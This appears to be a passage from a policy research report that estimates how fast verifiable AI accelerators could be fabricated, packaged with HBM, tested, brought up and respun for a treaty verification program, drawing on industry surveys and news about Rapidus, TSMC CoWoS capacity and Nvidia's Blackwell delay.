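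Rapidus also needs a full fab for its business plan to work, because depreciation costs the same whether the fab is busy or not, as Tom's Hardware points out. The company expects to go from about 6,000 wafer starts a month to 25,000 within the first year, but by July 2026 no customer had committed to a large order. Empty tools would make the early lots fast. If Rapidus reports 50 days in its first year of production, that figure should be judged against how full the fab was, because a conventional fab would also speed up at a quarter of its capacity.

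Yield is probably the more serious problem. Rapidus had published no yield figure by July 2026. It argues that single-wafer tools let engineers learn faster. A furnace treats every wafer inside it the same way, so each new setting needs another run, whereas a single-wafer tool can use a different setting for each of the 25 wafers in a lot. Faster lots also help, since a 50-day cycle allows seven rounds of trial and correction a year, compared with three at 120 days.

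This makes sense in principle, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) relays reports that yields were improving slowly and that Rapidus had missed a summer milestone for SRAM. Quick experiments don't help much if engineers can't identify the fault's cause.

Volume production is also further away for accelerators than for other chips. Rapidus still plans to start making standard 2 nm chips between October 2027 and March 2028, but Nikkei reported in December 2026 that production of high-performance chips for AI data centres would not start until fiscal 2028 (which begins in April 2028) or later. According to Faisal's summary, the company attributes the delay to growing customer demands, and the design kit for these chips should come around 2028.

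A treaty program might not need volume production. The German technology site heise suggested in *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer* that Rapidus could sell small batches earlier, and one would supply enough first samples. But engineers can't finish a reliable accelerator design without a suitable design kit, and they would have to redo much of the physical design of a chip already laid out for TSMC. An urgent program that tapes out in the next year or so should therefore plan on a conventional fab.

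### Why TSMC can't simply copy it

A foundry can start putting five wafers in a carrier immediately, and fabs already do this for some urgent lots. Replacing batch tools with single-wafer tools takes much longer. A film from a single-wafer tool may differ slightly from a furnace film, which can change how the transistors behave. Semiconductor Digest says that each change of this kind requires new process characterization, and that large foundries with batch tools tend to get stuck partway through the switch.

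Batch furnaces coat both sides of a wafer, and the film on the back gives some protection from electrical damage during later plasma steps. Trecenti's single-wafer tools left the back bare, so Ikeda and colleagues had to adjust all the plasma processes. They could do so before they had many customers, but a foundry that changed a process already in use would have to show customers that chips in production still worked.

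Small lots would also strain the transport system if the fab used them for everything. A fab that finished 1,000 wafers a day and moved each lot 1,000 times would need 40,000 moves a day with 25-wafer lots and about 77,000 with 13-wafer lots. A tool that needs a setup or a check between lots would stop almost twice as often. An industry project on small lots, described by Semiconductor Digest, had to consider the equipment, transport and factory systems together for similar reasons.

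TSMC has little spare cleanroom space to try any of this. A new building designed for single-wafer tools would avoid much of the disruption, but it would take years.

### Leaving capacity idle instead

An established fab can shorten its cycle time without new tools by starting fewer wafers. The table applies Kingman's approximation to the 120-day lot, which spends 40 days in processing and 80 days waiting. It assumes the busiest tools are 90% utilized at the start. Some waiting comes from holds and transport, so the last column assumes that only half of the waiting is queueing and the rest doesn't change.

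| Utilization | Output | Cycle time if all waiting is queueing | Cycle time if half is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 120 days | 120 days |
| 80% | 89% | 76 days | 98 days |
| 70% | 78% | 61 days | 90 days |
| 60% | 67% | 53 days | 87 days |

A fab that cuts its output by 11% saves 22 to 44 days on every lot, but cutting output by another 22% saves only 11 to 22 days more. At $20,000 a wafer, a fab that makes 1,000 wafers a day would lose about $800 million a year by cutting output 11%.

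The fab can't make this change immediately, because it first has to work through the wafers already waiting. It starts with 120,000 in progress, as in the earlier example, and would have 67,000 to 87,000 at 80% utilization. Its busiest tools can finish at most about 1,110 wafers a day. If the fab keeps starting 890 a day, clearing the excess wafers takes at least five to eight months. It could clear them in one to two months by starting no new wafers, but that would anger its customers even more.

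A fab built for speed would be wasted on the first samples or a few thousand accelerators, because hot lots already skip most of the queue and a much faster lot might have to wait for its masks.

Leaving capacity idle makes more sense if a government takes over a whole fab to build a fleet, because the program's wafers then have no ordinary lots to overtake. The earlier example of 300,000 accelerators needs 15,000 wafers. At 89% of normal output, the fab would take about two days longer to start them all, but each wafer would finish 22 to 44 days sooner. The lost output outweighs the shorter cycle only if the program needs more than roughly 180,000 to 350,000 wafers, or several million accelerators. But the government would have to give the order months before tape-out, so that the queues were already short when the first wafers started.

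## Packaging, memory and production test

Turning finished wafers into tested accelerators usually takes about six to eight weeks. An urgent program could probably have a few hundred samples in about four weeks, but only if the HBM and other parts are waiting when the wafers arrive. HBM takes around six months to make, so a program that ordered it at tape-out would lose more time than the fastest hot lot saves.

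### From wafer to loose dies

For wafer test, the plant needs a probe card, which is a plate of fine contacts arranged to match the die, and software that controls what the test machine checks. Both are specific to the design, so the program should order the card at tape-out and write the software while the wafers are in the fab.

The test itself takes hours or days. If each die needs five minutes, a wafer with 60 large dies takes five hours, and a lot of 25 wafers takes 125 hours on one machine or about a day on five. A sample lot of five wafers would take about a day on one machine. The first wafers of a new design may take longer, because engineers have to find out whether a failure is in the die or the test.

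The plant also adds tiny solder bumps to the wafer, grinds the back to make it thinner, and cuts it into dies.

### How CoWoS joins the dies to memory

CoWoS stands for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, which describes the order of assembly. The dies go onto a wafer of interposers, thin layers that wire the logic to the memory. The plant then cuts the wafer and mounts each piece on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects the package to the outside.

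*AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the steps for CoWoS-S, the version with a one-piece silicon interposer. TSMC etches deep holes into a blank wafer and fills them with copper to form vertical connections through the silicon. It then builds several layers of wiring on top and finishes with copper pillars capped with solder. The interposer contains no transistors, so it needs far fewer steps than the logic wafer.

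When the dies are ready, a machine places the logic and HBM face down on the interposer wafer. An oven melts the solder, and the plant washes off the flux that helped the solder flow. Resin then fills the gaps under the dies and hardens in another bake. The plant adds more resin around the dies and polishes it flat. It then turns the wafer over and grinds the interposer down to about 0.1 mm, which exposes the copper connections on the back.

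Next, the plant puts larger solder bumps on the back, cuts the wafer into pieces and attaches each to its substrate. A metal lid over heat-conducting material usually completes the package.

None of these steps takes as long as processing 80 mask layers. Each accelerator has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, and an interposer wafer holds about 15 accelerators, so a machine has to place about 150 parts per wafer. At 20 seconds each, that takes about 50 minutes. The resin needs hours to harden, but most of the six to eight weeks must be waiting, inspection and transport.

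### How the variants differ

TSMC offers two other versions of CoWoS. According to 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？*, CoWoS-R replaces the silicon interposer with layers of wiring, while CoWoS-L, now the main version, uses small silicon bridges only where the wiring must be densest. CoWoS-L costs less than one large silicon interposer, bends less when heated, and allows bigger packages with more memory.

TSMC doesn't seem to publish separate cycle times for the three versions of CoWoS. CoWoS-R's interposer should be the quickest to make, since it needs no deep holes in silicon. CoWoS-L needs the bridges first and then the wiring around them. The plant can finish any of the three interposers before the logic dies arrive, so the difference should hardly matter to a program that orders early. It matters more if something goes wrong, because a replacement batch of the more complicated interposers would take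 longer.

An urgent program shouldn't choose its CoWoS variant by speed. Virtually all flagship accelerators use CoWoS-S or CoWoS-L, according to Futurum Group, and a chip based on one of them should keep the same variant, because changing it would mean redesigning the package.

### Stress testing, final test and the board

Some packages contain a weak joint or a flawed transistor that works at first but fails within weeks. To catch these, the plant can run each package at high temperature and raised voltage, which is called burn-in. Its length varies by product and manufacturers rarely publish it, but hours to a couple of days would be normal.

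Qualification is separate from burn-in. Engineers stress a sample of packages to show that the design will last. A standard qualification test runs chips hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A program can give samples to outside experts before the test ends. The plant can also keep building units during the test, though the program may have to scrap them if the sample fails.

Final test then checks the complete package, including the connections to every memory stack. Many companies add a longer test in which the accelerator runs real software on a board. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, relays a Taiwanese report from October that AI chips now take longer to test, which is tightening test capacity as well as assembly.

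The last step is to solder the package and its power supply parts to a board. A board factory can do this in days if it has already built and tested the bare boards.

### How long the whole sequence takes

Published figures cover only the total time. The research group Epoch AI assumes in its supply model that an accelerator goes through CoWoS about eight weeks before it ships. The Semiconductor Industry Association gave a general figure of six weeks in 2021.

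Epoch AI also estimates that the logic dies are fabricated roughly 16 weeks before shipment. If that refers to the middle of a four-month stay in the fab, the wafers are finished seven or eight weeks before shipment, which fits its packaging figure. Six to eight weeks between finished wafers and shipment is therefore a reasonable range for ordinary production, though Epoch AI treats both lags as uncertain.

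Public accounts of rushed CoWoS orders are hard to find, so the expedited time has to be estimated from fab cycle times. A hand-carry lot takes about 75 days in the fab instead of 120, and the same proportion would cut packaging and test to between four and five weeks. In the SMT2020 simulation, hot lots took 1.35 times the theoretical minimum. If ordinary lots take three times the minimum (an X-factor of 3), the same ratio would cut packaging and test to about three to three and a half weeks. Packaging has fewer steps than the fab, so staff can more easily watch over a small batch, but the first build of a new package is more likely to hit a problem. Four weeks seems a sensible planning figure for samples.

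The table divides these totals among the steps. The split is a rough estimate, and only the ordinary total has published support.

| Work | Ordinary | Rushed samples |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer test, bumping, thinning and dicing | 1–2 weeks | 4–6 days |
| Mounting on the interposer, resin and grinding | 2 weeks | 7–10 days |
| Substrate and lid | 1 week | 3–5 days |
| Burn-in and final test | 1–2 weeks | 4–7 days |
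| Board assembly and transport | 1 week | 3–5 days |
| Total | 6–8 weeks | 3–5 weeks |

Transport can take up several of these days, particularly for wafers from TSMC's Arizona fab, which go to Taiwan for CoWoS. TSMC plans packaging plants in Arizona, but they should reach mass production only by 2028, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. An urgent program is better off using a fab in Taiwan if it has the choice.

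Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up* reports that Rapidus wants to remove this delay by putting wafer fabrication, dicing and packaging on one site. That would avoid some handovers, but a program could get much of the same benefit by sending someone to receive the wafers at each facility.

### What the program can prepare beforehand

Wafer test and every later step need the logic die, so they have to wait for it. The parts that the die will join can be made in the meantime.

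The interposer's design depends on the positions of the die's bumps and the wiring between dies, which engineers know by tape-out. An interposer with ten mask layers, at 1.5 days each, would take about two weeks to process. Even if making the deep holes doubled that time, the interposer would be ready long before the logic wafers.

Substrates take longer because manufacturers build them up layer by layer. Public lead times for the very large substrates used in accelerators are hard to find, but two to three months is a cautious assumption. A program that orders a custom substrate at tape-out should therefore have it in time, though with little margin if the first batch is faulty.

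Probe cards, test sockets, lids, boards and cooling hardware cost little compared with a few idle weeks, so the program should order spares.

It could avoid most of these orders by adding the verification features to an existing accelerator and leaving the bump positions, memory connections and package size unchanged. Interposers and substrates from the existing product would then fit the new die. This may be difficult if the features need much extra area or their own external connections, but it would also save preparation time. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, TSMC plans to set the conditions for validating packages a year before mass production, and to publish them for comment six months before that. A completely new package could therefore take longer to prepare than the chip takes to make.

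The program should also be careful about mixing parts from different suppliers. TrendForce reports that their materials vary in how they bend and expand with heat, which makes the process harder to control. A few hundred matching substrates from one supplier would be safer than a mixture from four.

### Getting the memory early

An HBM stack consists of memory dies stacked on a base die. Hsu (2025), in slides for TrendForce, lists the extra steps. The memory maker etches holes through each wafer, fills them with copper, adds bumps to the front, attaches the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds it thin and adds bumps to the back. It then removes the carrier, stacks the dies and seals them in resin. One stacking method presses and heats the dies for each layer it adds, which makes it slower than melting all the joints at once.

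HBM takes more than six months from wafer start to final packaging, according to TrendForce figures reported by TweakTown. That is one and a half to two months longer than DDR5, the standard server memory, and HBM's yield is 20–30% lower. The figures date from around the start of 2024, but HBM stacks have since become taller, so there is no obvious reason to expect a big improvement.

The packaging plant can't start until it has both the logic and the memory. If $t_{\text{logic}}$ is the day when tested logic dies are ready, and the other terms are the days when the other parts arrive, packaging starts on day

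$$t_{\text{start}} = \max(t_{\text{logic}},\ t_{\text{HBM}},\ t_{\text{interposer}},\ t_{\text{substrate}})$$

The schedule allows 14 days from tape-out for the first masks, 75 for a hand-carry lot, and 5 for wafer test and dicing, so the logic is ready on day 94. The table assumes that HBM takes exactly six months and that the memory maker starts on the order at once.

| When the program orders HBM | HBM arrives | Packaging starts | Delay caused by HBM |
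|---|---|---|---|
| At tape-out | day 183 | day 183 | 89 days |
| 60 days before tape-out | day 123 | day 123 | 29 days |
| 90 days before tape-out | day 93 | day 94 | None |
| Bought from existing stock | Before tape-out | day 94 | None |

Ordering the HBM at tape-out would add 89 days to the schedule, about twice the 45 days that a hand-carry lot saves over an ordinary one. Even if the memory maker saved the same proportion of time as the logic fab, the HBM would arrive on about day 114, still 20 days late.

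TrendForce's "final packaging" might include joining the memory to the logic. If so, the memory stacks alone would take closer to four and a half months, and memory ordered at tape-out would still arrive more than a month after the logic.

Using memory from stock avoids this problem, if the memory has already been made. The program should choose a type already in volume production, because a treaty program gains nothing from the newest memory if an older type is easier to get. TrendForce (2024) reported that makers of HBM3 and HBM3e needed at least two quarters of learning to reach stable yields. The next generation, HBM4, also took time to qualify, and TrendForce (2026) reported that changes to Nvidia's schedule gave suppliers extra time to adjust it.

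The most likely source of memory stacks for samples is a company that already makes accelerators. Three hundred packages need 2,400 stacks, and such a company should have that many on hand for its own products. A government could pay it to give them up, or make that a condition of the contract.

Accelerator makers already stockpile parts this way, though sometimes the parts are logic rather than memory. In 2023, Nvidia had wafers for its H100 accelerator made well before it needed them and left them in TSMC's die bank until packaging became available, according to SemiAnalysis. TSMC's 5 nm lines were less than 70% full at the time, so starting early cost little. An urgent program, by contrast, can't get its new logic die in advance, though it can get the other parts.

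### Packaging and memory capacity in late 2026

Packaging is still scarce. TSMC's CoWoS capacity remained in short supply in the third quarter (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). In late October, Tom's Hardware covered a report, unconfirmed by TSMC, that it might raise its packaging prices by up to 20% (*TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). Chen expected long shortages of both CoWoS and HBM (2026, *AI hands foundries pricing power*).

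The shortage persists even though capacity has grown very fast. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Morgan Stanley puts TSMC's capacity at 130,000 a month for 2026, 200,000 for 2027 and 260,000 for 2028, according to 金融界's *大摩回击“AI资本开支见顶论”，预计2028年AI半导体资本开支继续“超车”，2.5D封装产能再增50%* (2026). Mizuho estimates 140,000 for 2026, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026).

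Morgan Stanley also estimated that the main customers want 1.38 million CoWoS wafers in 2026 and 2.68 million in 2027, 华尔街见闻 reports. If TSMC's capacity rises steadily from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 130,000 a year later, it can package about 1.2 million wafers in 2026, and demand would exceed that by 15%. If capacity then reaches 200,000 a month by the end of 2027, demand that year would exceed capacity by about 35%. The gap is smaller if Morgan Stanley's monthly figures are yearly averages rather than year-end levels, but demand would still exceed capacity in 2027.

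Customers have already claimed most of this capacity. Nvidia accounts for 780,000 wafers of the 2026 demand, or 56%, and 1.2 million of the 2027 demand, or 45%. An earlier DigiTimes report, relayed by Zuhair, said that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* forecasts that AMD's share will rise from about 9% to roughly 20%. Together, the two companies would therefore hold about 65% in both years, and Google's and Amazon's chips take much of the rest.

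This makes it harder to find room in packaging than in the fab. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, by value, but only about 12% of leading-edge logic production. A government could have made room for its wafers at the fab by delaying phone chips, but at the packaging plant it would mostly have had to delay other accelerators. The difference remains, though it has probably narrowed now that accelerators use more 3 nm wafers and server processors use more CoWoS.

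A government could get around the shortage by working with one of the large buyers, which is probably the most realistic way to build a fleet quickly. If Nvidia, for example, packaged verifiable accelerators in place of ordinary ones, it could use the slots and memory it had already booked. The world's supply of accelerators would stay about the same, and no other company would lose its place in the queue.

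Outside packaging firms are another option. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts 26 million high-end cloud accelerators for 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them and other firms the remaining 3.7 million or so. Firms such as ASE and Amkor can do similar work, but in 2023 Patel and colleagues noted that these firms had to buy their silicon interposers or bridges from a foundry. A package designed for TSMC's process would also need changes. TSMC may outsource only the final step, attachment to the substrate, and Morgan Stanley expects it to use more partners for this. Outsourcing that step helps with volume but adds another handover, so samples are better kept in one plant.

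New packaging lines won't arrive in time for the first chips. Equipment takes at least seven to nine months to deliver (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*), and the plant then has to install it and prove that it works. TrendForce (2025) reports that TSMC has to order packaging equipment while a product is still in development, because customers now expect to go from a final design to mass production in three quarters instead of seven. A government that wants extra capacity for a fleet should likewise order the equipment before tape-out.

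### Why samples are easy to rush and fleets aren't

Two 800-square-millimetre logic dies and eight memory stacks cover about 2,500 square millimetres, not counting the gaps between them. So about 15 such packages fit on a 300-millimetre interposer wafer, allowing for waste at the edge. The table compares three orders with a capacity of 130,000 wafers a month, assuming no losses.

| Packages | Interposer wafers | Share of one month's CoWoS capacity | HBM stacks |
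|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 | 0.015% | 2,400 |
| 100,000 | 6,700 | 5% | 800,000 |
| 300,000 | 20,000 | 15% | 2.4 million |

The sample order is smaller than one ordinary lot, so a plant could fit it between other jobs, and an engineer could follow it from machine to machine. The memory comes from existing stock, and if a tool breaks, the plant can move the work to another tool.

None of that works for 100,000 packages, because moving to the front of the queue doesn't change the amount of work. If the program gets 1% of TSMC's capacity, packaging takes about five months. With 5%, it takes one month, but other customers have to go without 6,700 wafers' worth of accelerators.

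Test time grows with volume in the same way. If each package occupies a test position for two hours, 300 packages need 600 hours of testing, which 20 positions can finish in 30 hours. 100,000 packages need 200,000 hours, which would take even 200 positions about six weeks. The program can test early packages while the plant assembles later ones, so not all of this time adds to the schedule, but the program still needs enough test machines.

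Larger packages would increase the number of wafers needed. DIGITIMES's forecast implies that TSMC will package about 22 million high-end accelerators in 2027. With 2.4 million wafers at most, that is a little over nine per wafer, though server processors and network chips will use some of the wafers. At ten packages per wafer instead of 15, the order for 300,000 would need 30,000 wafers.

A fleet of 300,000 accelerators would be just over 1% of the 2027 total in the same forecast. Packaging that many is possible within months if governments and the large buyers agree to it, but covering a large share of new AI hardware would take millions of accelerators.

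### When skipping a test costs more than it saves

The plant tests each part before assembly because it normally can't replace a bad logic die once the die is on the interposer. If it attaches a bad one, it also loses the other logic die and all eight memory stacks.

Let $p$ be the chance that a logic die mounted in the package works, $m$ the same chance for a memory stack, and $a$ the chance that assembly itself does no damage. If faults are independent, the share of good packages is

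$$Y = a\,p^2\,m^8$$

The headline of Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, suggests that $a$ is about 0.98 for TSMC's assembly, although a new package might start lower. Suppose that 99% of memory stacks work, as do 70% of untested logic dies, 95% of logic dies that pass a quick wafer test, and 99% of those that pass a full test.

| Wafer test | Good packages | Packages to build for 300 good ones | HBM stacks lost | Packages to build for 100,000 good ones | HBM stacks lost |
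|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 677 | 3,000 | 226,000 | 1 million |
| Quick | 82% | 368 | 540 | 123,000 | 180,000 |
| Full | 89% | 339 | 310 | 113,000 | 103,000 |

Skipping wafer test for a fleet would delay the program, because it would waste a million memory stacks during a shortage and require twice as many packaging slots.

The choice is less clear for samples. Skipping the test might save a few days but waste 3,000 memory stacks, a loss a rich program could afford if it had enough stacks. But a quick test keeps most of the benefit. It could check each die for short circuits and confirm that its main blocks respond, while a few dies go through the full test in parallel. The plant could then package the first dies that pass without waiting for the rest of the lot.

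Burn-in is safer to skip on samples than on the fleet. If a few samples fail after a month, the outside experts can use others. But a verification circuit that fails in a data centre might look like tampering, and inspectors would have to work out whether the owner had cheated or the chip had broken. Saving a day or two of stress testing wouldn't justify many such disputes.

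## Testing the first chips and correcting their faults

A well-prepared team can have a new AI accelerator running models about five weeks after the first chips arrive. But in recent surveys, most chip projects needed at least one corrected version, or respin, before volume production. For an urgent program, finding a fault and making the chip again would take about five months, so the risk of a respin adds more time to the schedule on average than a hand-carry lot saves.

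### Bring-up, step by step

Engineers first mount a sample on a board and connect a power supply that limits the current, because a short circuit could destroy one of the few samples. They raise the supply voltages one at a time and check that each is steady. They then start the clock generator and try the scan chain, a test circuit that links the chip's storage elements into long lines so that they can shift in a known state and read out the result. *Silicon Bring-Up*, by the engineer hyabc, describes working in this order, with an FPGA sending the test signals and recording the responses.

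The engineers test the memory next. Each HBM stack has more than a thousand data connections, and the engineers have to tune the signal timing until the test patterns they write to every stack read back intact. They then test the links between the two logic dies and to other chips. A failure may come from a bad joint rather than the design, so they compare several samples before concluding that the design is at fault.

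Until this point, the engineers have mostly controlled the chip from outside. Now it has to start from its boot ROM, a small program fixed in the silicon that loads the rest of the firmware. Once that works, the engineers run small calculations, then whole AI models, and compare the outputs with those from simulation.

A chip that works on a cool bench may still fail in a hot rack, so the last step is to repeat the tests at different temperatures and voltages. Testing 20 chips at every combination of five temperatures and five voltages takes 500 runs. If each run takes an hour, ten test benches can finish them in about two days, though some faults appear only after much longer runs.

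Parts that passed every earlier check can still fail when combined. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) explains that different teams often check firmware, power behaviour and security separately, and that some of their assumptions become apparent only at bring-up. A verification feature is especially vulnerable to this problem because it must monitor real workloads, depends on firmware, and must keep working when the power state changes.

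### How quickly recent accelerators started working

The South Korean company Rebellions says in Synopsys' *Rebels with a Quad* that it went from first silicon to a live demonstration of its REBEL-Quad accelerator in five weeks. It credits having most of the software ready before the chips arrived. It had run that software on an emulator, a machine that imitates the chip's logic. Synopsys sells the emulator, so the article is partly an advertisement, but ServeTheHome's *Rebellions REBEL-Quad UCIe and 144GB HBM3E Accelerator at Hot Chips 2025* reported the chip running at that conference in August 2025.

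FuriosaAI, another South Korean company, received its first RNGD accelerator chips from TSMC in May 2024. It says full bring-up took only weeks, and it presented a working card at Hot Chips that August, according to the announcement on TechPowerUp.

Companies rarely publicize slow bring-ups, so these cases probably show what a good team can do when little goes wrong. A chip also needs much more work after a demonstration before it can be sold. Digital Today (2026) reported that Rebellions was still giving live demonstrations at a conference in February 2026. Five weeks is a reasonable planning figure for samples that run real models, but customer shipments also require the temperature and voltage checks, qualification and a stable production process.

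### What a verification feature adds

During bring-up, engineers need debugging ports that let them see and change almost anything in the chip. On a deployed accelerator, those ports could let the owner forge the evidence that inspectors rely on. The program therefore needs some samples with open ports for its own engineers and others locked exactly as production units will be.

Each chip also needs its own secret key to sign its reports. The factory can write the key into fuses, which are tiny links that change permanently, or the chip can generate a key that never leaves it. The program records the matching public key, which lets inspectors check signatures without knowing the secret. Engineers should rehearse the key setup on the samples, including what happens if the power fails halfway through. A cheater could use a leaked key to forge reports. A rival government may also want its own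 people present when the factory sets up the keys.

Outside testers then try to defeat the feature. They might briefly drop the supply voltage to make the chip skip a signature check, measure its power use to work out the key, or load old firmware with a known security flaw. They might also open the package and probe the circuits, which uses up samples.

Baker and colleagues think it will probably remain possible to circumvent on-chip verification until research advances substantially. They suggest having companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in a public contest attack proposed designs. They also want a way to compare a scan of the finished chip with the design code, so that a suspicious government can check for hidden circuits. An urgent program can't count on solving these problems during a five-week bring-up.

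But the program can start some of the work early. Testers can attack the logic and firmware on FPGAs before tape-out, and only attacks that depend on the physical chip have to wait for samples. The program could also reuse a security block that others have already examined, such as Caliptra, an open-source design for data-centre chips. In CHIPS Alliance's *Developer Spotlight*, Stefano Righi of the firmware company AMI defines production readiness as silicon validated together with the firmware it will run. By that standard, a chip that resists attack while running test firmware isn't ready, because the production firmware could have its own vulnerabilities.

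### How often first silicon needs correction

The best-known figures come from a survey by Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, and Wilson Research Group. In the *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), only 14% of chip projects achieved first-silicon success, meaning the first version could go into production, and three quarters were behind schedule.

The 2024 survey had 597 participants. According to Clarke, in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design*, they were verification engineers and executives, with 31% from North America, 29% from East Asia, 26% from Europe (including Turkey and Israel) and 11% from India. Some worked on FPGAs, and Wang (2026) points out in *Between Spark and Silicon* that the 14% and 75% figures apply only to those who worked on custom chips.

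A newer edition, Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), puts first-silicon success even lower, at 5%, and most respondents reported several versions before production. Of the survey's 604 participants, 320 worked on custom chips. Five percent of 320 is 16 people, but sampling error alone is unlikely to hide a true rate above 10%. The sample also suits this question because participation from CPU, GPU and AI accelerator projects was particularly strong.

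The long-term trend is less certain. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Harry Foster of Siemens EDA said the rate was historically around 30% and had fallen to 24% in the survey before the 14% result. But Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that the survey switched in 2024 from industry mailing lists to a sample provider, so part of the drop to 14% could come from a change in who answered. The 2024 report, however, describes its sample as drawn from industry lists. The fall from 14% to 5% is a safer comparison, although a larger share of difficult accelerator projects might explain some of it.

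Synopsys, a competitor of Siemens EDA, found a lower rate in its own 2024 survey of users. Its *Mastering AI Chip Complexity* reports that at least 58% of chips needed a respin and that logic errors were the main cause. Some of those respins were planned from the start. Both companies sell tools for finding faults before tape-out, so they have a reason to draw attention to failures, but most projects probably do need at least one respin.

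### Why a faulty chip may still be useful

The first chips may still be useful even if a fault requires a respin before mass production. Slides by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, list several ways to deal with mistakes after tape-out. Designers include "chicken bits", settings that can turn off a risky new circuit if it malfunctions. Firmware can avoid an operation that produces wrong results, and some chips can load a patch that replaces part of the boot ROM. These workarounds may slow the accelerator, but engineers can continue testing everything else.

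These remedies work less well for verification features. Turning off a faulty logging circuit would leave a working accelerator without the feature it was made to provide. Inspectors would also want proof that the owner couldn't turn the circuit off later, so production chips would need a fuse that permanently locks the setting. A patchable boot ROM raises a similar worry, because whoever can sign a patch can change what the chip reports.

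A chip can also work perfectly and still need new masks because too few copies survive manufacturing. Nvidia's Blackwell had this problem in 2024.

### Blackwell's mask change

Nvidia unveiled Blackwell in March 2024. In May, according to CIO Dive, it expected production shipments to start in its second fiscal quarter, which ended on 28 July, and to ramp up in the third. But at the start of August, *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) relayed a report that design flaws had delayed the chip.

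Later that month, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company had changed the Blackwell mask to improve yield. Chief executive Jensen Huang said the change was complete and the design had needed "no functional changes", according to CRN's *Nvidia*. In October, Huang told reporters that the flawed chip had worked but its yield was low, and that the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault (Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee, 2024, *Nvidia’s design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says*).

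Nvidia's public statements didn't identify the faulty part. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) relayed rumours that Nvidia was redesigning the top few wiring layers, the bumps, and the silicon bridges between the compute dies. It also named warping of the package as a problem. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell Overcomes Delays, as GB200 Reportedly Sets for December Mass Production* cited a Taiwanese newspaper's report that the change covered six mask layers and didn't require a new tape-out, because the problem was in the wiring. Both accounts put at least part of the fault in the wiring above the transistors.

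The table shows how the dates moved. The server dates come from Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December*.

| Milestone | Original plan | Revised plan or result |
|---|---|---|
| First production shipments | May–July 2024 | Only samples shipped that quarter |
| Production ramp | August–October 2024 | November 2024–January 2025 |
| Servers with 72 GPUs | Early November 2024 | January 2025, later brought forward to early December 2024 |

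The ramp therefore slipped by about a quarter. Volume then grew very quickly. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, according to Statementdog's call transcript, *輝達 (NVDA) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

Nvidia's sample shipments hardly stopped, with 13,000 shipped between August and October, according to Statementdog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. That is more than a treaty program would need for a serious pilot. A flaw that halved the yield would require perhaps one extra lot for a sample program, but twice as many wafers for a fleet.

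Nvidia's problems continued after it fixed the chip. In November, Fortune (2024) relayed a report that Nvidia had repeatedly asked suppliers to change its server racks because they overheated. The Information's *How Nvidia and Big Customers Finally Conquered Blackwell ‘Challenges’* reports that large customers struggled with the new systems' complexity and were slow to use them at scale. A verification program that puts its new chips into existing, proven servers would avoid some of these problems.

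### The expected delay from a respin

If $p$ is the chance that the program needs a respin, the expected time to a correct chip is

$$T = T_{\text{first}} + p\,(T_{\text{diagnosis}} + T_{\text{second}})$$

If the first masks take 14 days, a hand-carry lot 75, packaging and test 28, and bring-up 35, the first pass takes 152 days. Engineers might then need another 30 days to find the cause of a fault, design a correction and check it. The second pass repeats the 117 days of manufacturing, but two weeks of bring-up should be enough because the software and boards already work. The second pass would therefore take 131 days, and with the 30 days spent on the correction, a respin would add 161 days.

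A correction that changes only the upper wiring can be much quicker if the fab has held some wafers partway through production. Designers often scatter spare transistors across a chip so that new wiring can connect them. If the fab held the wafers after layer 50 of 80, the last 30 layers would take about 28 days, instead of 75 days for all 80, and the respin would add 114 days.

| | $p$ = 58% | $p$ = 95% |
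|---|---|---|
| First pass | 152 days | 152 days |
| Average total with full respins | 245 days | 305 days |
| Average total with upper-wiring respins | 218 days | 260 days |

The 58% comes from Synopsys' survey and the 95% from the 5% success rate in 2026. Either could be too high for a program that makes small changes to a proven accelerator. Both are probably too high for samples, because testers can use them despite many faults. For a fleet, a figure in this range is a sensible starting point.

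These are averages, and no single program would match them. With full respins, the correct chip would arrive on about day 152 if the first version worked, or about day 313 if the second did. The formula also assumes that the second version works. If that version had a 30% chance of needing another full respin, the average would rise by 28 days where the first version's chance of a respin is 58%, and by 46 days where it is 95%. Security faults could take longer still, because outside testers might need months to find them.

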